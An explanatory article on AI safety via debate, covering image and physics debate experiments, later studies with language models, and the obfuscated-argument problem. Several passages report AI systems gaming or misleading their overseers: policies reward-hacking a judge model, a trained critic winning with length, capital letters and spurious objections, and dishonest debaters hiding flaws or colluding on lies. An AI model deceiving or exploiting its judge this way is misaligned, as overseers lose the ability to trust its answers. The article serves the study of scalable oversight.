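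The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. Before each game, the honest debater named the true digit and the dishonest debater named a false one. They then took turns revealing pixels, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. The debaters chose their pixels with Monte Carlo tree search, which needed no training. It tries out many possible continuations of a game and chooses the move that looks best, and here it ran 10,000 trials per move. The search had access to the judge, so it could calculate exactly how the judge would respond to any set of pixels. The researchers played nine games for each picture, one for each possible lie, and counted the picture as a win for the dishonest debater if any of the lies succeeded.

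| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins when the lie can change | Honest wins when the lie is fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The judge did far better with pixels chosen by two opponents than with random ones, even though one opponent was trying to fool it. This is probably because a picture contains more pixels that support the truth than support any particular lie. In one example from Irving and colleagues, the picture shows a 5 and Alice argues that it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. Bob responds by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have nothing.

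The dishonest debater commits to its lie in advance so that the honest debater has only one digit to rule out. In the version without this commitment, the dishonest debater won whenever the judge's best guess was wrong, so it could steer the judge towards an 8 and, if the honest debater blocked that, towards a 3 instead. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, the honest debater won only 51.0% of the time in that version, barely better than with random pixels. The rule against switching from Alaska to Hawaii has the same purpose.

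When the lying debater still won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example by calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. This is probably because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The best evidence against an 8 is a black gap where its line should be, and the honest debater could not show one.

The experiment gives little evidence about how debate would work with human judges. The debaters could reveal only genuine pixels, whereas most statements in an argument could be false. The judge had no opinions about the subject and didn't have to follow any reasoning. Random pixels are also an easy baseline to beat, and the comparison doesn't show whether a single adviser choosing all the pixels would have helped just as much.

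*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 reworking of the experiment, compares debate with consultancy, in which one agent picks an answer and all the evidence for it. The judge saw four of each picture's 36 squares. When the judge had trained only on random squares, debate led to the right answer more often than consultancy on all six sets of pictures, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points when the agents searched as hard as they could. But averaging the judge's guesses over random sets of squares did almost as well as debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared once the judge had trained on evidence that the agents selected, and both methods reached about 94% accuracy on MNIST.

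This suggests that in 2018 the opponent mainly protected an unprepared judge from misleading evidence, and that the mechanism in the theorem contributed little. Random evidence is also unusually helpful with pictures, because a few random squares are often enough to identify a digit, whereas a few random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it.

OpenAI also built a website where three people could play a similar game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie to the third, the judge, about which it is. The two can say anything and draw rectangles to mark places in the photograph, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice points out that grass would also be green at the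 top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a particular spot, and Alice reveals that pixel. One pixel each is usually enough, because a player who doesn't reveal a pixel to challenge a claim about its colour has effectively conceded the claim.

In informal games at OpenAI, held before the group's formal trials with people, the honest player usually won. The liar needed time to invent a consistent false picture, so the players usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information. Two players may agree on the colour of every pixel and still disagree about whether a dark patch is a nose or a shadow, and then the judge's own knowledge of animals matters. Irving and colleagues accepted that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for hard moral questions.

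### What could go wrong

The paper has a long section on how debate could fail. In 2019 Irving called human flaws the most important reason for concern. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's reply may rest on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. The paper suggests using a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, and identifying questions where nobody should trust the verdict.

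In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people and ten little-known topics in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges picked the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Hearing from a single adviser didn't help, but a weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges were still weak after the debate, since random guessing would score 50%.

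Debate helped weaker AI models much less as judges, and in some settings it made them worse. This matters for the original plan, in which a model would judge most of the training debates. However, Carro and colleagues used general-purpose models rather than a reward model trained on human verdicts about debates.

People may also fail to follow a debate. Irving and colleagues imagined one about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice, who disputes the proof, has to name the first mistake, so she can't move to a new line whenever an objection fails. The debate can then narrow to a single inference, which a judge with some training in logic might check without knowing the terms in it. The researchers expected readers to find this unconvincing, and asked whether a debater could slip in an invalid step that looked valid. For questions that are too hard, they wanted the judge to reward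 an agent that admits ignorance and can defend the admission. If judges reward this too readily, both agents will learn to say that nothing can be known.

If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using the same network for both sides makes them roughly equal. The paper also suggests giving each agent access to the other's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. This would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

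Two equally capable debaters still need to know something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another criticised or endorsed it. Adding the critic helped the judge in three pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This gives no support to the complexity argument, which relies on many rounds, but the experiment didn't train the models to debate.

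Training could also be unstable. Both agents might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then be unable to respond when one of them starts lying again. Keeping older versions as opponents can help, since some of those still lie. But Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that self-play converges to optimal play, and they based their hope on its success in games such as Go. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further at the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving now works. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Elasky and colleagues point out that this argument still has to assume that the training converges.

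Chance events cause a different problem. In the prime-counting debate, every false total leads to a false claim about a single number. But suppose Alice says that a fair coin came up heads a thousand times in a row. Each toss could well have been heads, so Bob can't point to a wrong step, even though the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. A dishonest agent could cheat this way whenever a question involves simulating something random, such as the weather. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the simulation repeatable, but the researchers doubted that real agents could learn to debate such a simulation, and left the problem open.

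Even simple statistics are awkward to debate. To debate the average height of everyone alive, the agents would have to keep dividing the world's population in half, which takes about 33 steps. Irving suggested instead picking one person at random and penalising Alice by the square of the difference between her figure and that person's height. Her best strategy is then to state the true average immediately. He had no such solution for the intuition of a forecaster who has studied years of weather and feels that it will rain tomorrow. If debate can't use this kind of pattern recognition, other systems may outperform it.

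One part of the paper is titled "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Irving and colleagues thought it safer to keep the two agents opposed than to reward both when both are honest. No one has an independent test of honesty, so agents rewarded together could agree on the same lie and share the reward. The researchers also noted that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a system to fool whatever is judging it. To make the judge harder to manipulate, they would keep statements short, so that Bob could step in before Alice had finished. This protects the judge only if Bob recognises the attempt and the judge is still willing to listen to him.

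Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a more basic objection in MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?*. He said the agents may already need a good grasp of human values to debate questions of value in terms a person can follow, which would put "the cart before the horse". Irving had a similar worry that if the model standing in for the judge had to reach human level before the debaters could train, someone would have to align that model first. He hoped that checking whether one statement follows from another would be much easier than producing a long argument, but he considered the question unresolved.

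### How debate differs from amplification

In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same problems, because they correspond to two equivalent definitions of the complexity class PSPACE. Debate matches the definition based on games of polynomial length between opponents, and amplification matches the one based on recursion of polynomial depth, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller parts of a problem. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly compares how a debate narrows to an easily checked claim with how factored cognition divides a task into manageable pieces.

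The main practical difference is who asks the subquestions. In amplification, the person asks them and needs every answer that matters, while in debate the opponent picks the subquestion most likely to discredit the answer. Irving returned to his example of racial bias in hiring. People who don't want to be racist might divide the decision into sensible parts and still let the candidate's name influence each one, because none of them thinks to ask about it. A debater could raise the question for them. Irving thought this made debate "cognitively kinder" to people, who might need a lot of training to break questions down completely.

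Debates can also be shallower than amplification. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing pairs, amplification needs about ten levels of subquestions. A debate needs two statements, in which Alice names the best destination she can find and Bob names a better one if he can. Irving also expected amplification to lead people into questions about method. He said Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought leaned towards starting with how one should choose a holiday, while a debate could start with a destination such as Alaska or Bali.

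But debate depends more on strong debaters than amplification does. Bob's silence about a thousand destinations is reassuring only if he could have found a better one, which is the black swan problem again. Amplification can also move on to harder questions by building on those the model has already learned to answer, whereas debates would have to keep getting longer. Irving expected that another method would eventually have to replace debate, and suggested using debates of perhaps a hundred statements to help find it.

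Debate and amplification also use different training signals. In debate, the judge's verdict covers the whole exchange, and the agents learn from it by reinforcement. In the simplest form of amplification, the model learns to copy an answer at each step. Irving and colleagues pointed out that researchers could mix the two. They could turn the part of amplification that asks subquestions into an opponent by training it to expose inconsistencies in the model's answers, or they could start the debaters off with statements written by people.

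Both methods also need a person who can recognise a lie once someone has asked the right question about it. The group then tested this with people as the debaters.

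## Debates between people as a test of the method

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, proposed testing debate with people in every role, because no AI system at the time could hold a serious argument about physics or ethics. Two experts stand in for future AI systems, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, and a layperson decides who is telling the truth. The idea resembles "Wizard of Oz" studies in computing, in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine, but in these debates everyone knows that the debaters are people.

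Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given kind of question and a given judge. The results of a few debates can't answer this. Most experts have practice only in telling the truth, so the honest debater may win because the other is unpracticed at lying. Debaters would need training, and even then someone might later find a better way to lie.

They also suspected that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out would reach better verdicts than they would alone, but a judge who likes having a bias confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it. Nobody knew which kind of judge most people would be. In a 2018 talk, Askell had suggested finding or training "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events better than many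 professionals. The quality of ordinary judges mattered too, because Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands of people and millions of short judgments to train an advanced system.

Few questions make a fair test. The experimenters have to know the answer, and the judge has to find the wrong answer plausible. The full argument has to be too long for one debater to write out, since otherwise the opponent adds nothing, and the judge needs some facts to check. Human debaters who lie may give themselves away by their tone of voice or by pausing to think, while an AI system might not. A judge who reads a finished transcript doesn't see some of these clues.

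OpenAI tried a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, about whether two complexity classes are probably equal, even the layperson who had sat in on the debate sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised. In the next debate, the judge could interrupt with questions. One debater falsely claimed that a quantum computer can quickly solve satisfiability, the problem of whether any choice of inputs makes a circuit output "true". Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest one used it to argue that the liar's algorithm broke the rule that probabilities add up to one. All the judges, including several who only read the transcript, identified the liar. Irving and Askell offered this as an illustration rather than data.

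### The 2019 experiments

Barnes and colleagues ran their debates in the second half of 2019. In the first design, two debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters in any form they liked. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, would act as judges, reading the transcripts and picking a winner. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before reading anything and, harder to beat, their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might defend either the right answer or the wrong one.

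The team moved away from this plan, partly because Mechanical Turk workers tend to rush. But even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate didn't reliably find the right answer. In theory, the honest debater can always steer the argument towards the flaw in the other side's case, but the dishonest debater often evaded the point and drew attention elsewhere.

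Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, not just a modest gain over a baseline. They set a new target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. Progress towards this target was also quicker to measure than a small statistical difference, so the team could change the rules more often.

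The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems that need little mathematics. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in short quotations. They preferred physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts, which they expected would also happen with advanced AI systems.

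Good questions were hard to find. They had to be questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single insight could settle. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos clearly show how the springs behave, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. For some other questions, the team noticed a reasonable case for a second answer only when preparing the dishonest side.

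By the end of the year the team had a routine. They ran debates, mostly among themselves, and whenever the dishonest side won, they looked for the reason, designed a rule to address it and tried again. If a set of rules held up, they planned to test it with harder questions and more debates, and to offer cash prizes to anyone who could break it.

Barnes and colleagues don't report how often judges were right in these debates, and neither do Barnes and Christiano in *Debate update* (2020). Both write-ups describe how debates failed and how the team changed the rules in response, but they can't show how much any one rule helped.

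### Evasion and structured rounds

The first problem was that dishonest debaters avoided answering questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater replied by asking what "density varying" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which points each side had answered, and the debaters ended up repeating their most persuasive arguments in slightly different words.

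The team replaced free conversation with rounds:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four claims in support of their position. The position and the claims together can take up at most 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection to their own argument.
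4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That decides the whole debate.

Because the debaters wrote at the same time, neither gained from going first or last. In step 4, the team let the dishonest debater choose the objection, to make the test harder. The judge could read earlier rounds for context but had to concentrate on the final one, which was supposed to concern something small and specific.

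The judge also knew that exactly one debater was honest, so the judge could accept any claim both debaters agreed on and should rule against a debater who had clearly lied. But in real training, both models might lie. Barnes and colleagues pointed out that honesty is still the best strategy as long as the judge prefers an honest debater to every kind of dishonest one more than half the time. They also noted that if a judge rewards only complete honesty, a model gains nothing by becoming slightly less dishonest and may never learn the honest strategy.

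The team was less sure what a judge should conclude from a conceded objection. If the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning, any objection with a better chance than that is worth raising, even a weak one, and the honest debater may be better off conceding it than risking the whole debate on it. So a concession doesn't show that the objection was right, although the team instructed judges to treat it as probably right.

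### The iceberg and cross-examination

Short, precise rounds also made ambiguity a worse problem. It was hard to explain exactly what a phrase meant in 250 characters, especially to someone who didn't know the subject, and the dishonest debater could choose a meaning later.

In the iceberg debate, an iceberg containing a large pocket of air floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg floats lower and displaces more water, making some spill over. The water level actually stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the escaping air weighs almost nothing. The dishonest argument sounds right because "the iceberg" can mean two things.

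| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |
| The ice alone | Yes | No, because the ice only takes up space that the air used to occupy |

Each reading makes one step of the argument true and the other false. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denies that the water spills over, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the ice and the air. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this didn't reliably work within the character limit. The judge also couldn't simply rule against whoever was ambiguous, because honest debaters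 are ambiguous too.

A conversation with Chelsea Voss inspired the solution. Under the cross-examination rule, a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent, made just after the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was later challenged, so it can't adapt its answer. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each, and the judge sees only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote.

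The honest debater can therefore ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases, because the air escapes and doesn't sink. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater quotes both. If a copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and then show the judge the refusals. Barnes and colleagues thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

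Models are easy to copy, but the experiments used people, so the team needed a substitute for copying. The first version relied on good faith. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debate went back to the round in question, the other debater committed to an answer, and the debate resumed from there. A second version used teams of two. A teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answered the question, which gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant. The researchers had not yet tried this version when they published the 2019 results.

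### Why cross-examination reaches NEXP

Cross-examination also raised the theoretical limit of debate with a fast judge from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time. Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE because a computer with room for one transcript can find the best play by trying every continuation in turn, reusing the same memory each time.

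Suppose a debater makes a false claim about the result of a computation with $2^n$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ for $n = 100$. As in the prime-counting debate, the dishonest debater has to say what state the computer was in halfway through, and the honest debater then challenges the half that contains the error. After $n$ halvings, only one step is left for the judge to check.

This fails if the state is too large to write down. The dishonest debater can then only describe the midpoint vaguely, and can fill in the details after learning which half is under challenge, so that they follow correctly from the start if the first half is attacked, or lead correctly to the claimed result if the second half is. In the first round, one well-chosen question about a single bit can expose this. In later rounds, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch are vague. There may then be exponentially many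 ways to fill in each of them, in which case no manageable number of questions will expose the dishonest debater.

Cross-examination fixes the details in advance. Let $S_k[i]$ be the answer that a copy from the start of the debate gives when asked for bit $i$ of the state at step $k$. The copy doesn't know which half anyone will challenge, so its answer can't depend on that. Its answers to all possible questions form one enormous table, which nobody writes down.

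If the claim is false, the table has to break the rules of the computation somewhere, say between steps $j$ and $j+1$. The honest debater steers the halving to that point. A single step depends on only a few bits, so the judge can read all of them. There are then two possibilities:

- The dishonest debater gives the same bits as the table, and the judge sees that they break the rules.
- The dishonest debater changes a bit, and the honest debater quotes the copy's earlier answer as a contradiction. If the copy answers inconsistently, asking several times will probably reveal that too.

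For a problem in NEXP, the table contains the claimed solution and all the work of checking it. The judge can hold a debater to this exponentially long table after reading only a tiny part of it.

For the argument to work, the honest debater has to find one error in a table with $2^n$ rows and know what the opponent's copy will say. Barnes and colleagues assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each knows everything the other knows. They also worried about how real models would learn to play, because a debater gains by being hard for its opponent to predict but has to give the same answers as its own copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move and cannot agree on one in secret. They suspected that such a game has no stable solution, so training might never settle.

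### Framing, loops and probabilities

A dishonest debater can also mislead without saying anything false, by dividing the problem up so that true claims point to the wrong answer. An honest debater who has to attack one claim at a time then has no false claim to attack. In 2019 the team noticed that the honest side did worse when it could only criticise how the other side had framed the problem, which is one reason the new rules made both debaters build their own case.

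By December 2020 they had a more direct solution. Barnes and Christiano describe adding to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can accept each claim and move the debate to this question to explain why the claims don't support the conclusion. The debaters had also switched from arguing about whether a statement is true to arguing about which of two answers to a question is better, since a statement's truth can be unclear even when the facts are known. "The King of France is bald" is a standard example, because France has no king.

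Another problem came from choosing the next topic at random from the two debaters' suggestions. Whenever the dishonest debater got to choose, they could raise the same question again, so the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide. To discourage this repetition, the team had both debaters say at the end of each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one was willing, that debater chose the next topic, and if neither was, the debate ended.

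Uncertain claims needed a different kind of scoring. Suppose the best available estimate is that an event is 98% likely. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The event happens 98% of the time, and whenever it does, the dishonest debater's figure looks better, so a model trained to win as many debates as possible would learn to exaggerate.

The solution was a proper scoring rule, under which a debater's expected score is highest when they state their true estimate. The team's version scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. When the event happens, the honest debater trails by $\ln(0.9999/0.98) \approx 0.02$. When it doesn't, the honest debater leads by $\ln(0.02/0.0001) \approx 5.3$. Over a hundred such claims, the honest debater loses about 2 points and gains about 10.6. The debaters therefore have to train to maximize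 their expected score rather than their number of wins.

Sometimes the honest debater knows that two claims, A and B, can't both be true but doesn't know which one is false. Saying that each is 50% likely would leave out the connection between them. The rules let debaters make one answer conditional on another, so the honest debater can say that A is 50% likely and that B is impossible if A is true.

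The team also improved the judging. They recruited online workers again, this time through a service called Positly, and kept only those who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but didn't already know the answer. A separate person, who knew no more physics than the judges and didn't see the debate, settled disputes about what the original question meant.

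Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, and the iceberg example makes that plausible. But the people who designed the rules also ran most of the debates, and they published no comparison of judges' accuracy with and without a given rule. By the end of 2020 they had found a dishonest strategy, the obfuscated argument, that none of these rules could stop.

### Later tests on hidden texts

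Later researchers mostly returned to hidden texts and comparisons with a baseline, both of which the OpenAI team had moved away from. In a hidden-text debate, the debaters read a long passage, and the judge sees only the question, the arguments and some quotations. These debates are much easier to run than physics debates because the questions come with known answers and any careful reader can be an expert.

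The results depended partly on who debated and what the judges could see. Carro and colleagues review this work and report that the first short debates, in 2022, didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate led judges to the right answer more often than a single adviser did when skilled people debated, but not when the language model GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than having the judges answer alone.

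Elasky and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence in the hidden text. That would be useful, but the 2019 debates tested whether a judge can follow reasoning about concepts they don't understand, and success with hidden texts is only weak evidence that a judge can.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train models on this task. Two copies of a debater based on Claude 2, a language model from 2023, each wrote one argument for a different answer without seeing the other's. A program marked the quotations that came from the passage. The debater's reward depended on how strongly a judge model favoured its answer, and the judge was trained on the correct answers. On 500 questions not used in training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions and answer choices stayed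 at about 67%, so the arguments did provide useful information.

But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. When one debater was much stronger than the other, the judge often sided with the stronger one, whether or not it was right. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) claims to be the first to show that training debaters raises judge accuracy, and says that earlier training had not significantly increased it.

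Barnes has continued to argue for the standard she helped set in 2019. In 2025 she said that human experiments should use well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and should test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. Researchers who only want to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many debates, so they can put few resources into each one, which makes the debates shallow.

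The recent study by Carro and colleagues shows the difference between these standards. Each participant read one debate, in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words. Debate raised accuracy by a statistically significant margin, but only to 57.6%. Accuracy was 75% among judges who rated their confidence afterwards at 85 or more out of 100, but they made little more than a quarter of the judgments. The result is a success by the measure most studies use, but it is a long way from 90%. However, the participants had no training as judges and couldn't question the debaters, so the result doesn't show what an experiment like Barnes's would find.

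### Training models to debate

The original proposal was to train models through debate, and by 2026 models were good enough to test it on difficult problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human judge. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

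One policy, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both sides. As Alice it solved a problem, and as Bob it criticised the solution. A weaker model that didn't change during training then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure this policy's results, not to train it. For comparison, they trained one policy with the same judge and no Bob, and another directly on the correct answers.

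| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. This gain of two percentage points matters less than what happened later in training. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell even as the judge's rewards kept rising, but with Bob, her accuracy levelled off near its peak. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

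An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism made up for this. This is some evidence that further rounds help in training, although Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals made no difference when models had not been trained to debate. In the three pairings where a critic helped in their tests, it mainly reduced how often the judge accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is the more important kind of error to prevent in training, because every wrong solution the judge accepts teaches the policy to produce more of them.

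The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 50 to 150 words. Even then, he accompanied his real objections with bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" mistake, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton wrote in a post with the same title as the paper. In a similar project by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

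Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this because they keep only Alice's first answer once training is over. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that he may lie. The OpenAI team wanted rules under which the honest side wins, whereas Brown-Cohen and Kenton only need Alice to give better answers when she expects a ruthless critic. But the judge still has to notice when Bob is right, and the word limit may prevent Bob from explaining a subtle flaw. The 2019 debaters had the same trouble with their 250-character limit.

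## Obfuscated arguments: flawed reasoning that neither debater can pin down

The OpenAI group's rules for debates between people help only an honest debater who knows where the other side's argument goes wrong. For example, cross-examination can stop an opponent from changing the meaning of a word, but the honest debater has to know which word to ask about. In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know some step must fail, but neither can say which one. The two researchers called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

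Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and exactly one is false. If the judge has time to check ten steps and nobody can say where to look, the chance of finding the flaw is 1%. All ten steps will therefore pass 99% of the time, compared with 100% for a sound argument of the same length. A judge who began undecided, at 50%, should be only about 50.3% confident that the argument is sound after seeing ten correct steps. The judge would have to check 900 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw.

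The judge also can't rely on what the debaters say, because an honest debater may say that there is a flaw but be unable to locate it, and a dishonest debater facing a sound argument can say the same thing. Obfuscated arguments win if the judge rules against anyone who fails to name a flaw, but if the judge distrusts every long argument, sound ones lose too.

### A number whose factors nobody can name

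Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding those primes is far beyond any known method, but a computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, using tests that don't involve finding a factor.

In the example, the debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (other than itself). The honest debater says it does, and offers a test result and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one to challenge, here and at each further split, could factor the number. Bob could win the prime-counting debate of 2018 because he knew the true count in each half of the range, whereas the honest debater here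 knows only that a factor exists.

The dishonest debater can insist that the proof of the test's reliability contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this would work in practice. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so the dishonest debater's failure to find one is good evidence that the proof is sound. The judge could also read the whole proof, which is fairly short.

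The main difficulty arises when the honest debater can't persuade the judge that someone would have found a flaw if there were one. That claim may be false, or the debater may not know whether it is true. The debater may also know from long experience that it is true but be unable to turn that experience into an argument.

### The evidence from physics

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could use an obfuscated argument on every physics question they were studying. They published argument trees for three questions, about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each tree, answers to subquestions support a wrong answer, and answers to further subquestions support those. At the early branches it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except to check every point in the tree.

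The researchers also drew partial trees for honest arguments, and these were long and fragile too. Two of them had around 30 points each with less than half of the tree filled in. The clearest disagreement at the bottom of these trees was over a claim that one debater considered about 100% likely and the other 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. In another honest tree, about three icebergs, they expected the honest debater to lose if the judge had to rule on one point, because they hadn't worked out which Wikipedia quotations would support it.

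The researchers made these examples themselves and didn't measure how often such arguments succeed. When a reader asked whether they had shown the trees to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". In an April 2021 interview with Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, Barnes said that she and Christiano had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them", and been convinced enough to move on to other work. She called the result "really not very solid" and hoped that someone would test it properly. But she also thought that failing to reproduce it with people might not prove much, since people don't usually think this way and models trained to win debates could become very good at it.

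Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate may take more computation than the debaters have, as in the example of the single black swan. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language can frequently create this situation on purpose, and that the result is hard to tell from honest play. The earlier worry concerned particular hard questions, but if the 2020 finding is right, a dishonest debater can make an easy question hard.

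An obvious countermeasure is to let the honest debater argue that the whole line of reasoning looks suspicious. Barnes and Christiano thought this was the next thing to try but doubted that it would be enough. For example, a physicist may feel that a problem will be messier to solve using forces than using energy. The feeling may be well founded, but it comes from having solved many problems, and a judge who has solved none can't check it.

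### What the theorems had left out

The group's theorems about PSPACE and NEXP had encouraged it to expect more, since they suggested that a correct argument could win even if it was exponentially long. Both theorems assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, but the group hoped that real models would represent problems in clever ways that replaced an enormous amount of explicit reasoning, and that they could spell out whichever small part the judge needed to see.

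An obfuscated argument defeats this hope because its structure needn't match the way the honest debater thinks. The debater's own concepts give the right answer quickly but don't show which of the opponent's steps is false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters themselves are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This is the class of problems for which one short written argument can convince a fast randomised checker. (The letters stand for Merlin, who writes the argument, and Arthur, who checks it.)

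Some arguments fail if any one step is wrong. An honest debater who doesn't know where the flaw is can only pick a branch at random, and a computer could do that without a second debater. To catch a single flaw reliably, the judge has to check nearly the whole argument. The debaters might as well write out everything and have a model trained to imitate the judge read all of it, but this works only for arguments short enough to write out.

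Barnes told Filan that the general proof had been "a bit of a headache" and that she wasn't sure they had got all of it right. When some steps are alternatives to one another, it is less clear what the simpler equivalent of a debate would be. So MA is best understood as the limit the researchers expected for debate under the rules at the time, which later rules might exceed in special cases.

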